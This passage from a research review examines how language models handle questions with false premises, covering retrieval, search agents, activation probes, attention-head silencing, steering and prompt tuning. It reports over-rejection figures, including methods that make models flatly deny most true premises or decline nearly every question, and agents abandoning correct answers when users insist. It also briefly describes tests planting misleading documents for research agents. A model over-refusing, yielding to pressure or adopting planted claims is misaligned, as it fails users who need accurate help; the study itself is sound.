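When Yu and colleagues introduced CREPE in 2022, they found that retrieval didn't help. They trained small classifiers to detect false premises, varied the text each one could read, and also had people try the task. The scores are macro-F1, which averages F1 over the two labels.

| Available text | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Question only | 66.9 |
| Question and retrieved Wikipedia passages | 66.3 |
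| Most upvoted comment only | 68.6 |
| Question and most upvoted comment | 75.6 |
| People who searched the web | 70.9 |
| People who read the comment | 85.1 |

Yu and colleagues attributed 86% of the missed false premises to poor retrieval. In 42% of the misses, the retrieved passages were on the wrong topic. In 32%, they were on the right topic but unrelated to the false premise, and in 12%, they were relevant but too indirect.

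The gap between passages and comments exaggerates what perfect retrieval would achieve, because annotators used the same comments to decide which premises were false. The wording of comments also tends to reveal the verdict. In a sample of 50, 68% contained a cue such as a negation or "actually", which helps explain why the comment alone was more useful than the question alone. However, better models can gain more from imperfect passages. Wang and Blanco drew their CREPE evidence from the same retrieved passages, and it raised GPT-4o's score by 6.6 points.

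Irrelevant evidence still caused 24% of the errors that Wang and Blanco examined. For "How to open the door in the house?", the search returned text about open houses, where buyers view a property. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, extra passages also hurt some checkers, though they helped others.

A passage can also be relevant but out of date. Whether "Why did the minister resign?" has a false premise may depend on this morning's news. In *IRB*, Do, Taleka and colleagues (2026) include each page's publication date and the current date in the prompt, so that the model can at least notice when a source is old. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (2026) describes a test that uses outdated pages and pages that answer a slightly different question, such as one about another year or place.

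### What silence means

Qin and colleagues publish a case in which a checker reached the right verdict without good evidence. The question is whether *The Dark Knight* won at the 16th Screen Actors Guild Awards, and the retrieved triple records that it won at the 81st Academy Awards. The checker correctly flagged the question, but a film can win both awards, so the triple doesn't contradict the premise. The checker apparently treated the lack of a matching fact as proof that the premise was false. This works on KG-FPQ because its false questions come from the same graph as the retrieved triples, but it is much riskier with ordinary text or any incomplete database.

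Some premises are easier to refute because only one answer can be true. A ship is built in one place, so a page showing that the *Titanic* was built in Belfast rules out Southampton. Premises about awards, cousins or cast members are harder to refute because finding one doesn't exclude another, as Daswani and colleagues found when labelling Syn-QA².

How much silence should count against a premise depends on whether the source would have mentioned it if it were true. Let p be the probability that the premise is true before the search, and m the probability that the search would find support for a true premise. If the search never finds support for a false one, then after finding nothing the probability that the premise is true is

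p(1 − m) / [p(1 − m) + (1 − p)]

Suppose p is 0.9. If m is 0.5, the premise is still 82% likely to be true after a failed search. If m is 0.95, that probability falls to 31%. A failed search makes this premise more likely false than true only when m is above 0.89. A search of a complete list of Nobel laureates easily exceeds that threshold for a claim about a Nobel Prize, but a search that returns four Wikipedia passages usually won't for a claim about someone's cousin.

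A practical remedy is to let the checker answer "cannot tell". *LLMpedia* (2026) describes a fact-checking prompt that calls this verdict "insufficient" and reserves "refuted" for claims that conflict with a positive statement in the evidence. Without this rule, a judge tends to treat missing evidence as contrary evidence and so labels too many claims false. Wang and colleagues likewise attribute much of the over-flagging in their experiments to checkers that reject whatever they cannot verify.

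Some test sets make this confusion harder to see. Kim, Htut and colleagues (2023), in *(QA)²*, group false and unverifiable assumptions together as "questionable". A checker that calls a premise false whenever it finds no evidence could score better on (QA)² than it should. Unverifiable premises are also common. Kim and colleagues found that such premises could explain about 21% of the unanswerable questions in Natural Questions, a set of real search queries.

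A search program can also deliberately look for contrary evidence. *FALCA* (2026) describes an agent that searches for evidence against a proposed answer before looking for support. This agent must distinguish a contradiction from a lack of evidence, and it also challenges wrong assumptions in the main agent's approach. The same strategy could be used to check a user's premise.

### Assistants that search

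Giving current models search results doesn't reliably make them notice false premises. Do and colleagues made questions from facts in Wikipedia, then changed a surname or a date in some of them to create a false premise. The prompt offered "False premise question" as a possible reply. The table gives the percentage of questions each model got right. Of the questions with true premises, it includes only those that need one step of reasoning.

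| Model | False premise, no retrieval | False premise, with retrieval | Sound, no retrieval | Sound, with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 24.0 | 50.5 | 39.4 | 83.5 |
| GPT-5 mini | 8.0 | 35.0 | 12.9 | 81.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 11.5 | 14.5 | 15.4 | 80.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.0 | 2.8 | 28.3 | 82.5 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10.0 | 1.5 | 11.1 | 80.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 12.2 | 5.0 | 13.1 | 75.2 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 31.0 | 20.5 | 7.7 | 73.5 |
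| DeepSeek-R1 | 39.5 | 22.8 | 10.9 | 78.5 |

Retrieval greatly improved every model's answers to questions without false premises. On questions with false premises, it clearly helped only GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini, and four models did worse with it. Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek-R1 tend to label any question as having a false premise, so their scores without retrieval on these questions are misleadingly high. Retrieval likely helps less with false premises because the passages match everything in the question except the altered detail, and the model answers as if that detail were right or a harmless slip. Someone who merely mistyped a date may want such an answer, but the model should still mention the error.

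An agent that runs its own searches can also fail to use what it finds. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) gave each model research questions, each with a wrong answer it had produced from memory. When the user insisted that this answer was right, Nemotron's accuracy fell by 32.9 points and gpt-oss's by 12.6, even though the supplied passages contained the correct answer.

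In separate tests with search, placing the right page at the top of the first results often didn't help because the agent never opened it. Giving the agent the decisive passage directly worked much better, raising accuracy by 51.0 points for Qwen3.5 and 22.4 for Nemotron compared with a neutral passage. These tests used only about 25 questions per model. They also used wrong answers stated openly, which are easier to notice than a premise buried in a question.

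Agents can also adopt false claims from their sources. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) tests this by planting credible-looking documents that support false conclusions. Models consistently recognise the planted material as misleading when asked to verify it, but agents that write long research reports still sometimes adopt its false conclusions. Checks before and after the research reduce these errors but don't eliminate them.

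However, a false premise in the request doesn't necessarily lead an assistant to unreliable sources. In *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025) asked four assistants about 100 claims, posing sometimes as a fact-checker and sometimes as someone who believed the claim. With GPT-4o, the share of unreliable sources was 1.8% for fact-checkers and 2.7% for believers. With the other assistants, the difference was less than half a percentage point. But the claims came from published fact-checks, which don't exist for most everyday misconceptions, and GPT-4o and GPT-5 cited at least one fact-checking site in about 89% of conversations.

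### The cost of looking things up

Wang and Blanco's basic prompt used 151 tokens per question. Retrieved evidence added 304 tokens, and listing and checking the assumptions added another 102 tokens and 4.7 calls to the model. Without evidence, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 used 568 more tokens than the basic prompt and cost five times as much to run as GPT-4o. It was still less accurate on all three test sets than GPT-4o with evidence. Qin and colleagues report that their method adds 0.6 seconds per question, not counting retrieval time.

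Agents that search repeatedly can require far more computation. Pagadala and colleagues allowed up to 20 rounds of searching and reading. With the decisive passage already in its prompt, Nemotron still used up its search budget without answering in 19 of 51 attempts.

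## Where inside the model does a false premise register, and can that be used?

A model's internal activations usually predict whether a question's premises are true better than the model's own verdict does. On real questions from Reddit, scores computed from the activations separated false premises from sound ones with an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.78, while asking the same models directly gave 0.43 to 0.67. These scores are accurate enough to make a model more selective about when to object, but too weak to rely on alone. Researchers have also altered the activations to make models correct people more often. This can work, but none of the main experiments tested how it affects answers to questions with true premises, and a similar change made models decline almost every question.

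### Activations and attention heads

A language model turns each token of a prompt into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, 32 of them in several of the models below. The numbers are the activations. Each layer adds two things to every token's list:

xₗ = xₗ₋₁ + aₗ + mₗ

Here xₗ₋₁ is the list before layer l, aₗ is what attention adds, and mₗ comes from a small network that works on each token separately. Much of a model's factual knowledge seems to be stored in these networks. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens. Each layer has dozens of attention heads, which each weight those tokens differently. In "What colour are the sun's eyes?", a head might add information about the sun to the list for "eyes".

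*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) argues that researchers have to alter an attention head to establish what it contributes to the output, because plotting which tokens the head gives most weight to only suggests hypotheses.

### The heads that carry the false detail

Yuan, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Whispers that Shake Foundations*, were the first to trace false premises to particular attention heads. They studied two sizes of Llama-2, an open model from 2023. To select facts the model knew, they took a triple such as (Albert Einstein, was awarded, the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1921), asked the model for the last item, and kept the triple only if the answer contained that item. They then swapped in a false item and put the result into a question template, such as one asking why Einstein received the 1920 prize. They used four templates for prizes and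 four for films.

Because of this selection, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 100% on direct questions about the films. It scored 24.3% on the false-premise versions. An answer counted as right if it contained the original fact, here 1921. This rule fails a reply that correctly denies the 1920 prize but doesn't give the right year, and it passes one that mentions 1921 without saying the premise was false.

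To find the heads responsible, Yuan and colleagues added a fill-in-the-blank sentence after the question, beginning "According to my knowledge", and recorded the score P(O) that the model gave the true item O in the blank. They ran the model three times:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the original question, and the program saves the output of every head.
2. In the masked run, a placeholder such as "XX" replaces the false item, and the program saves the outputs again.
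3. In the last run, the model processes the original question with one head's output taken from the masked run and every other head's taken from the clean run. This gives a new score, P′(O).

The influence of that head is P′(O) − P(O). A positive value means the true answer became more likely when this one head stopped carrying the false item, so the head normally hinders recall of the fact. Yuan and colleagues repeated this for every head and found that a few, mostly in the first half of the network, had far more influence than the rest. The same heads stood out across questions.

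The method, FAITH, sets the output of these heads to zero at the tokens of the false item. It zeroes five heads in the 7-billion-parameter model (about 0.5% of its heads) and 15 or 20 in the larger one (about 1%). The table compares FAITH with the best of three other methods that alter a model's activations or how it picks words.

| Model and questions | Unchanged | Best other method | FAITH |
|---|---|---|---|
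| Llama-2 7B, prizes | 14.4% | 23.2% | 38.6% |
| Llama-2 7B, films | 46.5% | 51.5% | 77.7% |
| Llama-2 13B, prizes | 4.8% | 23.6% | 24.3% |
| Llama-2 13B, films | 24.3% | 37.5% | 59.0% |

Yuan and colleagues describe the gain as nearly 20%, which matches the smallest of the four gains; the other three are between 24 and 35 points. In the smaller model, silencing five random heads had no effect (accuracy on films was 46.2%), and silencing heads located with prize questions worked about as well on films as silencing heads located with film questions. The larger model's results were less consistent. When they located its heads using a single wording of the film question, average accuracy reached only 45% for one wording and 50% for another.

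FAITH can't detect a false premise, because it needs the false words marked in advance to silence the attention heads there. A developer could silence them at every name and date instead, but Yuan and colleagues didn't test how that affects questions with true premises.

It is also unclear what the heads do. Yuan and colleagues plotted two that attend mostly to the current token and its neighbours, and concluded that such heads fail to capture the connection between the false item and the subject, and so disturb recall. A simpler explanation is that these heads pass along the year mentioned in the question. Silencing them would then partly delete "1920" from the question and leave the model to fall back on 1921. If so, FAITH suppresses the mistake instead of helping the model detect it, and the person who asked may never learn that the year was wrong.

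Repeating what the prompt contains may also be a general property of attention. *From Architecture to Output* (2026) compares ordinary models with Mamba models, which replace attention with a running summary of the text. When a 31-line text contained a planted falsehood, the attention models with at least 410 million parameters repeated it in at least 94.6% of cases. The four Mamba models of similar size did so in 29% to 76%. Restricting the test to facts the models knew made little difference to the attention models. (A running summary may also simply lose a line from a long text, which would protect a Mamba model from falsehoods and truths alike.)

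*Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals* (2026) reports that the attention patterns distinguishing wrong answers from right ones are spread over many heads, mostly in the middle layers, so the figure of 1% should not be generalized to all errors. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (2026) tested ten models on questions about what a user had just claimed to believe or know. When the claim was false, attention to it was higher for wrong answers than for right ones in all ten models, and the difference was significant in nine. This comparison averages attention over all heads and layers, and it is observational, so it does not show whether the extra attention caused the errors.

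### Reading a false premise from the activations

A probe reads a model's activations without changing them. In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, Wagner (2026) tested how well probes detect false premises in CREPE, the set of Reddit questions. The sample had 500 questions with a false premise and 500 without. Wagner ran each question through five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters and recorded each model's activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything.

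Wagner compared two kinds of probe with several signals from the model's output. One was a logistic classifier. The other, called difference of means, subtracts the average activations for sound questions from the average for false-premise ones and scores a new question by how far its activations lie in that direction. An AUROC of 0.75 means that a random false-premise question is scored as more suspect than a random sound one three times out of four.

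| Signal | AUROC on CREPE, lowest to highest of five models |
|---|---|
| Confidence in the answer (trained classifier) | 0.50–0.58 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is right | 0.54–0.58 |
| Asking whether it can answer correctly | 0.54–0.66 |
| Asking whether the question has a false premise | 0.43–0.67 |
| Logistic probe on the activations | 0.69–0.73 |
| Difference of means on the activations | 0.74–0.78 |

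A model's confidence is almost useless for detecting false premises because the models answer questions with false premises as fluently as sound ones. Confidence can help show whether an answer is right. On SelfAware, which mixes factual questions with ones that have no definite answer, it separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.84.

Yuan and colleagues reported a much stronger link between uncertainty and false premises, with an AUROC above 0.9 for Llama-2 13B. But their measure sorts a model's sampled answers into right and wrong before computing the uncertainty, so it requires the correct answers in advance and can't be used to detect false premises in new questions.

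Asking the models directly whether a question had a false premise worked little better than using their confidence, because the models classified nearly every question as sound. Qwen2.5 7B gave "no false premise" an average probability of 93% on sound questions and 84% on faulty ones. When Wang and colleagues showed the same model true presuppositions as bare statements, it rejected most of them, so its bias evidently depends on how the question is asked.

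The comparison somewhat favours the probes because they were trained on labelled CREPE questions, while the direct prompts included no examples. When trained on SelfAware instead, the probes scored 0.65 to 0.70 on CREPE. For four of the five models, this was little better than asking the model directly.

### Why near-perfect probes are suspicious

On SelfAware itself, the logistic probes reached 0.97 to 0.99. Wagner checked how much of this came from the wording by training a classifier only on which words each question contained. It scored 0.87 without access to any language model. SelfAware's unanswerable questions are often philosophical or speculative and its answerable ones are mostly trivia, so the two kinds use different vocabulary.

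On CREPE, where both kinds of question come from the same forum, the word classifier scored only 0.59, so the probes led it by more than they did on SelfAware, even though their own scores were much lower. The CREPE scores are the better guide to real questions.

A score of 0.7 is of little practical use. Wagner also chose thresholds meant to let a model answer at most 15% of the false-premise questions. On held-out questions, those thresholds let through only 9% to 27% of the sound ones, so a model using them would decline most of the questions it should answer.

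### Using a probe to decide when to object

A weak signal is better used to select questions for closer checking. Wagner tested this on 120 false-premise and 120 sound CREPE questions that the probe had not trained on. The standard prompt asked for an answer in a few words. A second prompt also told the model to point out any false assumption instead of answering. In the gated version, the 35% of questions that the probe scored as most suspect got the second prompt, and the rest got the first. The table gives the share of questions whose premises each model contested.

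| Which questions get the second prompt | Llama 3.1 8B: false | Llama 3.1 8B: sound | Qwen2.5 7B: false | Qwen2.5 7B: sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| All | 74% | 57% | 76% | 78% |
| A random 35% | 26% | 20% | 27% | 27% |
| The 35% the probe picks | 42% | 14% | 41% | 16% |

When told to look for false assumptions in every question, Qwen objected to sound premises slightly more often than to false ones. Llama did a little better, but some of its objections were false, such as a claim that Neosporin, an antibiotic ointment, is not an antibiotic. The instruction made both models object more often without making them much better at telling which premises were false.

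The probe partly corrected the models' difficulty in telling false premises from true ones. The gap between the detection rate and the false-challenge rate grew from 17 points to 28 for Llama and from −2 to 25 for Qwen. However, the detection rate fell sharply, and the gated models missed more than half of the false premises.

Llama's ratio of false premises contested to sound ones contested roughly doubled, from 1.3 to 3.0, although Wagner describes the result as tripling the precision of its challenges. With equal numbers of false and sound premises, the share of challenges that were warranted rose from 56% to 75%. If only a quarter of questions had a false premise, as on the forum itself, that share would rise from 30% to 50%.

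The zeros in the first row probably understate how often the models object to false premises in ordinary use. A prompt that asks for a few words leaves little room to object, and Wagner counted only explicit denials that matched a list of templates.

A reply can contest a false premise without correcting it. Wagner compared the replies with CREPE's own corrections, using a program that tests whether one text follows from another. With the second prompt on every question, Llama gave a correct correction for 47% of the false-premise questions and Qwen for 61%. Of Llama's explicit denials, 53% passed the test. Wagner didn't report that share for the gated version, but if it were the same, Llama would explicitly and correctly deny about 22% of the false premises. The true figure could be higher, because the program misses some good corrections that use different words.

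Reading the activations takes almost no extra computation, because the model produces them anyway. Wagner ran all the experiments on a laptop. But the method requires access to the model's internals, so an outside developer could not use it on a model available only through a company's chat service.

### A direction for unanswerable questions

The difference-of-means method follows Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*. They studied questions that come with a passage of text, which may or may not contain the answer. For each layer and each of several positions after the question, they computed

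v = (average activations, unanswerable) − (average activations, answerable)

This gave many candidate directions. To choose one, they added each to the activations on separate examples and measured how much it raised the model's probability of replying "unanswerable". The chosen directions were near the middle of the network. A new question's score is h · v̂, where h is its list of activations and v̂ is the chosen direction scaled to length 1. The question counts as unanswerable if its score exceeds a threshold.

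In tests on Llama 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B, a trained classifier did slightly better than the direction on the dataset that supplied its training examples. On other datasets, the share of unanswerable questions the classifier caught fell by an average of 30.2%, compared with 7.4% for the direction. Lavi and colleagues also read 100 of the direction's errors and found that the label was wrong in 26 cases.

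False premises were harder to detect than missing answers. On CREPE, the directions scored an F1 of 36 to 46 with their original thresholds and 59 to 62 after Lavi and colleagues reset the threshold using CREPE questions. They scored 71 to 79 on SelfAware after the same adjustment, but Wagner's results with a word classifier suggest that SelfAware is easy to classify. Models evidently represent a false premise in a question only partly the same way as a missing answer in a passage.

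Lavi and colleagues then used steering, changing the models' behaviour by adding a multiple of the direction, α · v̂, to the activations. At α = 2, the models declined 96.8% of the unanswerable questions and 95.2% of the answerable ones. At α = −2, they declined 19.4% and 2.0%, respectively.

The arithmetic explains why strong steering makes the model decline nearly everything:

(h + α · v̂) · v̂ = h · v̂ + α

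Constant steering raises every question's score along this direction by the same amount, whether or not the question has an answer, so the gap between answerable and unanswerable questions stays the same. The effect is like lowering the threshold for objecting. Unlike constant steering, a probe that decides when to intervene, as in Wagner's test, uses that gap.

### Steering towards corrections

*Knowing but Not Correcting* applies steering to corrections. It starts with 300 requests that contain a false premise, such as one for the features of Tesla's Model S "when it first launched in 2008" (the car launched in 2012). Each request appears alone and then inside a routine task, for example with instructions to write for a literature review, use a certain format and add nothing else. GPT-5.1 corrected 96.3% of the premises when the requests appeared alone and 10.0% when they were inside tasks.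 The second figure is strict because each premise had up to ten task versions, and a single uncorrected reply counted as a failure. On the same measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 99.0% to 68.3%.

The internal analysis used 134 premises that Qwen3.5 9B had corrected when they appeared alone but accepted inside a task. The activations at the false claim were nearly identical in the two cases. At the end of the prompt, just before the reply begins, they diverged most in the middle layers. The paper concludes that the model registers the error either way and that the task instructions affect only what it writes.

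The steering direction is the model's average activation on requests presented alone minus its average on the same requests inside a task, computed from 30 separate pairs. The program adds this direction at layer 11 for every token the model writes. A second method, payload amplification, finds the part of the prompt that gains the most attention between early and late layers, then strengthens its representation in the last layer. The table shows the share of the 134 premises that the model corrected and its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning.

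| Method | Qwen3.5 9B: corrected | Qwen3.5 9B: MMLU-Pro | Llama 3.1 8B: corrected | Llama 3.1 8B: MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 77.6% | 39.6% | 21.4% |
| Prompt to check facts | 20.5% | 78.9% | 38.1% | 20.6% |
| Correction steering | 58.2% | 61.0% | 53.7% | 34.0% |
| Payload amplification | 32.8% | 86.7% | 50.0% | 28.8% |

Qwen starts at zero because the researchers chose premises it had failed to correct. Its 58.2% includes replies that expressed doubt but carried on with the task, whereas Llama's figures count only full corrections. Even so, steering helped Qwen far more than a prompt did. In a test on 20 requests, steering with the learned direction produced corrections in 50% of cases, compared with 10% for a random direction. On Llama, four methods scored between 50% and 56%, with no significant differences among them.

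Steering lowered Qwen's MMLU-Pro score by 16.6 points. The drop is probably real, since a test of 233 questions gives each score a margin of error of about five points either way. Its size is less certain, as are the gains elsewhere in the table. The scoring excluded replies that reached the length limit, so a method could change the score just by changing which replies were cut off.

The direction may also capture the absence of task instructions as well as a readiness to correct, because in every pair the corrected request stood alone and the accepted one came with task instructions. Steering a model along it could therefore make the model worse at following instructions in general, which might explain some of the drop in MMLU-Pro scores. Comparing corrected and accepted requests that all have task instructions would give a cleaner direction.

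No request in the experiment had a true premise. Steering applies the same push whatever the prompt says, so the arithmetic from Lavi and colleagues applies here too, and the steered model would very likely "correct" some true statements. Payload amplification depends more on the content of the prompt, but it locates the whole request about the Model S rather than the wrong year. Payload amplification corrected 43.0% of premises with a wrong detail about something real and only 14.5% of those about invented events, while steering corrected 60.8% and 54.5%, respectively.

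### Falsity or oddness?

A probe could score well just by detecting words that rarely appear together, a shortcut that a model could also learn from FalseQA. Such a probe would miss common misconceptions and flag true but surprising premises.

Some of the evidence for internal knowledge of falsity doesn't rule this out. *Knowing but Not Correcting* measures how low a probability Qwen assigns to the words of each false claim, and the values with and without task instructions correlate at 0.96. The paper takes this as a sign that the model registers the error in both cases, but both values come from the same false sentence. Without a true version for comparison, they show that the instructions barely affect how the model processes the claim, but not whether it processes the claim as false.

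Wagner found that low confidence in Gemma 2's answer was a good sign that a question named an invented country (AUROC 0.90), because the model is less confident about unfamiliar names. On CREPE, where the false premises are about ordinary things, its confidence was no better than chance at detecting them. Probes of the model still scored 0.70 and 0.74 there, so they must pick up something besides unfamiliar names and individual words. They may be detecting that the premise is false, or a subtler cue, such as the puzzled tone of a person who has misunderstood how something works.

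Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, tested plain statements instead of questions. They trained probes to separate true statements from false ones using the activations of ten models. They then made the statements less like ordinary text by adding typos, changing the word order, negating them, or translating them into French and Spanish. They trained new probes on these altered versions. For Llama 3.1 8B, the AUROC began at 0.96 or higher on simple facts and fell steadily as the model assigned lower probability to the wording. Because each new probe was trained on the altered text, a mismatch between its training and test data can't explain the decline. The decline also appeared on questions that the model had answered correctly in their original form, and larger models were no more robust.

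The internal signal of truth therefore depends heavily on familiar wording, though it reflects more than familiarity. This is a weakness for detecting false premises, because people who are confused about a subject often phrase their questions oddly, and many make typos or write in a second language. CREPE is somewhat reassuring because its questions come from real people, but they are all in English and from one forum.

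A direct test of whether a probe detects false premises or just odd-sounding ones would pair true premises that sound wrong with false ones that sound right. "Why does Venus take longer to spin once than to go round the sun?" has a true premise that surprises most people. "What did Einstein say when he accepted the Nobel Prize for relativity?" has a plausible but false premise, since he won the prize for his work on the photoelectric effect. A probe that scored the Venus question as more likely to contain a false premise would be measuring how odd the premise sounds.

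## How often do these methods make a model reject premises that are true?

Most methods that help a model catch false premises also make it reject more true ones. The increase ranges from almost none to nearly all of them. When Gemini 3 Flash answered the questions in Cancer-Myth directly, it fully corrected 29% of the false premises and denied none of the true ones. When it first had to say whether each question contained a false assumption, it fully corrected 92% of the false premises but flatly denied 94% of the true ones.

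### Many methods on the same questions

These figures come from a 2026 comparison by Wang and colleagues, which covers most of the methods described so far, but not preference pairs or reinforcement learning. They tested Gemini and four open models with around 8 billion parameters each on Cancer-Myth, CREPE, (QA)² and the single-step questions in Syn-QA². A judge model scored each reply from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), with separate scales for false-premise and sound questions.

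The table shows Gemini's results without retrieved evidence. Each cell gives the percentage of false premises Gemini fully corrected (a score of 5), followed by the percentage of sound questions it flatly rejected (a score of 1). In "verdict first", a method from Wang and Blanco, the model first judges whether the question contains a false assumption. If its answer is yes, the next prompt states that there is one and requests an explanation.

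| Method | Cancer-Myth | (QA)² | Syn-QA² | CREPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answering | 29 / 0 | 84 / 2 | 76 / 8 | 70 / 0 |
| Dual-critique prompt | 54 / 11 | 87 / 10 | 95 / 29 | 56 / 2 |
| Verdict first | 92 / 94 | 96 / 68 | 88 / 45 | 81 / 27 |
| List assumptions and check them | 57 / 12 | 87 / 8 | 93 / 26 | 70 / 2 |
| PreWoMe | 87 / 15 | 89 / 8 | 95 / 23 | 71 / 1 |
| Rewrite as a statement, then list and check | 84 / 22 | 85 / 7 | 91 / 21 | 69 / 1 |
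| Prompt tuned on false premises only | 97 / 15 | 81 / 2 | 95 / 34 | 81 / 5 |
| Prompt tuned on both kinds | 50 / 1 | 84 / 2 | 94 / 28 | 81 / 3 |

How often these methods reject true premises depends on the questions as well as the method. On Syn-QA², every method except plain answering rejected at least 21% of the sound questions. On CREPE, four of the seven methods rejected very few sound questions, but they corrected hardly any more false premises than plain answering did, and the dual-critique prompt corrected fewer.

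Three methods each raised full corrections on CREPE from 70% to 81%, but they differed widely in how many sound questions they rejected. "Verdict first" rejected 27%, while the two tuned prompts rejected 5% and 3%.

Smaller models reject many true premises even without special instructions. In this setting, the four open models tested on Syn-QA² flatly rejected 21% to 53% of questions with true premises. Some methods greatly increased these rejections while correcting only slightly more false premises. On CREPE, rewriting each question as a statement and checking its assumptions raised Llama 3 8B's full corrections from 16% to 22%, but raised its flat rejections of questions with true premises from 2% to 70%.

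Silencing attention heads had little effect in Qwen2.5 7B, changing full corrections by at most three points on any test set and flat rejections by at most five. However, Yuan and colleagues had located these heads in Llama-2, and heads in the same positions in Qwen may serve a different function.

### How common are false premises in real use?

Whether a method is worth using depends on the base rate, the share of all questions in real use that rest on a false premise. Wang and colleagues estimated this rate from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. They randomly sampled messages ending in a question mark and labelled them until they had 100 usable questions, discarding messages that weren't really questions, weren't in English or needed expert knowledge to judge. About 13% of the 100 had a false premise.

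With a sample this small, the true figure could easily be anywhere from 8% to 21%. The labels are uncertain too, because a second annotator agreed with the first on 85% of the questions, and two people who each marked 13% of questions at random would agree on 77%. Discarding the questions that needed expert knowledge may also have lowered the estimate, because people are probably more likely to be mistaken about technical subjects.

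CREPE's figure of 25% comes from a forum where people ask about things that puzzle them, so false premises may well be more common there than in ordinary use. Wang and colleagues also cite 21% from the 2021 study by Kim and colleagues, but that figure covers only the unanswerable questions in a set of search queries, so the share across all the queries must be lower.

The base rate of false premises may also change during a conversation. In *What Patients Really Ask*, Xiong, Jia and colleagues collected questions that people commonly ask Google about the 200 most prescribed drugs in the United States, and examined how the chance that a question is incorrect relates to the share of incorrect questions leading up to it. If mistakes cluster, a model should assign a higher probability to a false premise when the person has already made several.

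### Weighing the two kinds of question

Wang and colleagues combine the results for the two kinds of question into one score:

total = p · V_F + (1 − p) · V_T

Here p is the base rate, V_F is the average score on false-premise questions and V_T is the average score on sound ones. With plain answering on Cancer-Myth, 69% of Gemini's replies to false-premise questions scored 1, 1% scored 2, 1% scored 3 and 29% scored 5, so V_F is 2.19. Every reply to a sound question scored 5, so V_T is 5.00. At a base rate of 13%, the total is 0.13 × 2.19 + 0.87 × 5.00 = 4.63.

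The break-even base rate is the value of p at which a method's total equals that of plain answering. If the method gains G points on false-premise questions and loses L points on sound ones, the totals are equal when pG = (1 − p)L, so

break-even p = L / (L + G)

The prompt tuned only on false premises gains 2.71 points and loses 2.44, so it breaks even at 2.44 / (2.71 + 2.44), or 47%. The table shows the same calculation for every method, using Gemini's results on Cancer-Myth without evidence.

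| Method | False-premise score | True-premise score | Total at 13% | Break-even base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answering | 2.19 | 5.00 | 4.63 | – |
| Prompt tuned on both kinds | 3.01 | 4.89 | 4.65 | 12% |
| List assumptions and check them | 3.30 | 3.87 | 3.80 | 50% |
| Dual-critique prompt | 3.16 | 3.90 | 3.80 | 53% |
| PreWoMe | 4.52 | 3.64 | 3.75 | 37% |
| Rewrite as a statement, then list and check | 4.37 | 3.47 | 3.59 | 41% |
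| Prompt tuned on false premises only | 4.90 | 2.56 | 2.86 | 47% |
| Verdict first | 4.70 | 1.21 | 1.66 | 60% |

The prompt tuned only on false premises flatly rejected 15% of sound questions. Another 60% of its replies to sound questions scored 2, the mark for replies that are mostly needless doubt.

At a 13% base rate, only the prompt tuned on both kinds of question matches plain answering. Its lead of about 0.01 is negligible because the test had only 100 questions of each kind. When Gemini also had passages or web search, the two methods' totals stayed within 0.07 of each other, and neither was consistently ahead. Wang and colleagues conclude that plain answering is the best method by this score and "verdict first" is the worst.

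### How the prompts were tuned

The tuned prompts come from an optimiser introduced in *GEPA* (2025). It starts with a simple prompt, has a language model describe what was wrong with the resulting replies, and rewrites the prompt accordingly. It repeats this process, keeping a pool of the best versions. On six other tasks, it beat GRPO, the reinforcement learning method, by 6% on average while using up to 35 times fewer trial replies.

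In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash wrote the feedback, gave the scores, and graded the final test. Some of the improvement may therefore come from learning to produce answers that Gemini rates highly.

Tuning on both kinds of question worked much less well on CREPE and Syn-QA². The resulting prompt only matches plain answering when about 47% of questions have false premises on CREPE, and roughly half on Syn-QA². One likely reason is that the researchers chose between prompts using equal numbers of faulty and sound questions, up to 50 of each, which favours prompts that do well when half of all questions have false premises. A developer who expects 13% could weight the two kinds accordingly.

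An experiment by Zhu and colleagues suggests that the right mix is not enough. They used GEPA to tune a cautionary instruction on seven medical test sets, only one of which (14% of the mix) consisted of false-premise questions. They also tested MDAgents, a system in which several copies of a model discuss each case as doctors and assistants, with and without an extra agent that checks for false premises. The table shows accuracy before and after each change.

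| System | False premises corrected | Sound cancer questions handled correctly | Average on five other medical tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, tuned prompt | 12% → 68% | 88% → 59% | 66.0% → 58.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, tuned prompt | 41% → 88% | 96% → 68% | 82.6% → 76.0% |
| GPT-4o in MDAgents, extra agent | 2% → 81% | 90% → 35% | 81.0% → 78.2% |

(The paper's abstract pairs 80% of false premises corrected with 41% of sound questions misjudged, which doesn't match any single system here.)

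Tuning lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's average over all seven test sets from 78.6% to 76.6%, and GPT-4o's from 61.4% to 59.7%. The optimiser therefore selected instructions that did worse on the mix it was tuning for. It had only five training and five validation examples from each set, probably too few to show the decline. The drop on the five other tests is a further harm, because a false-challenge rate doesn't count ordinary questions that the model accepts but answers badly.

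The cancer questions whose premises are true are harder than most. A language model wrote them to contain false premises, and they passed further checks by models, but doctors then found nothing false in them. Wang and colleagues used the same set, so both studies probably overstate how often these methods would reject an ordinary patient's question.

### The fine-tuned model that rejected everything

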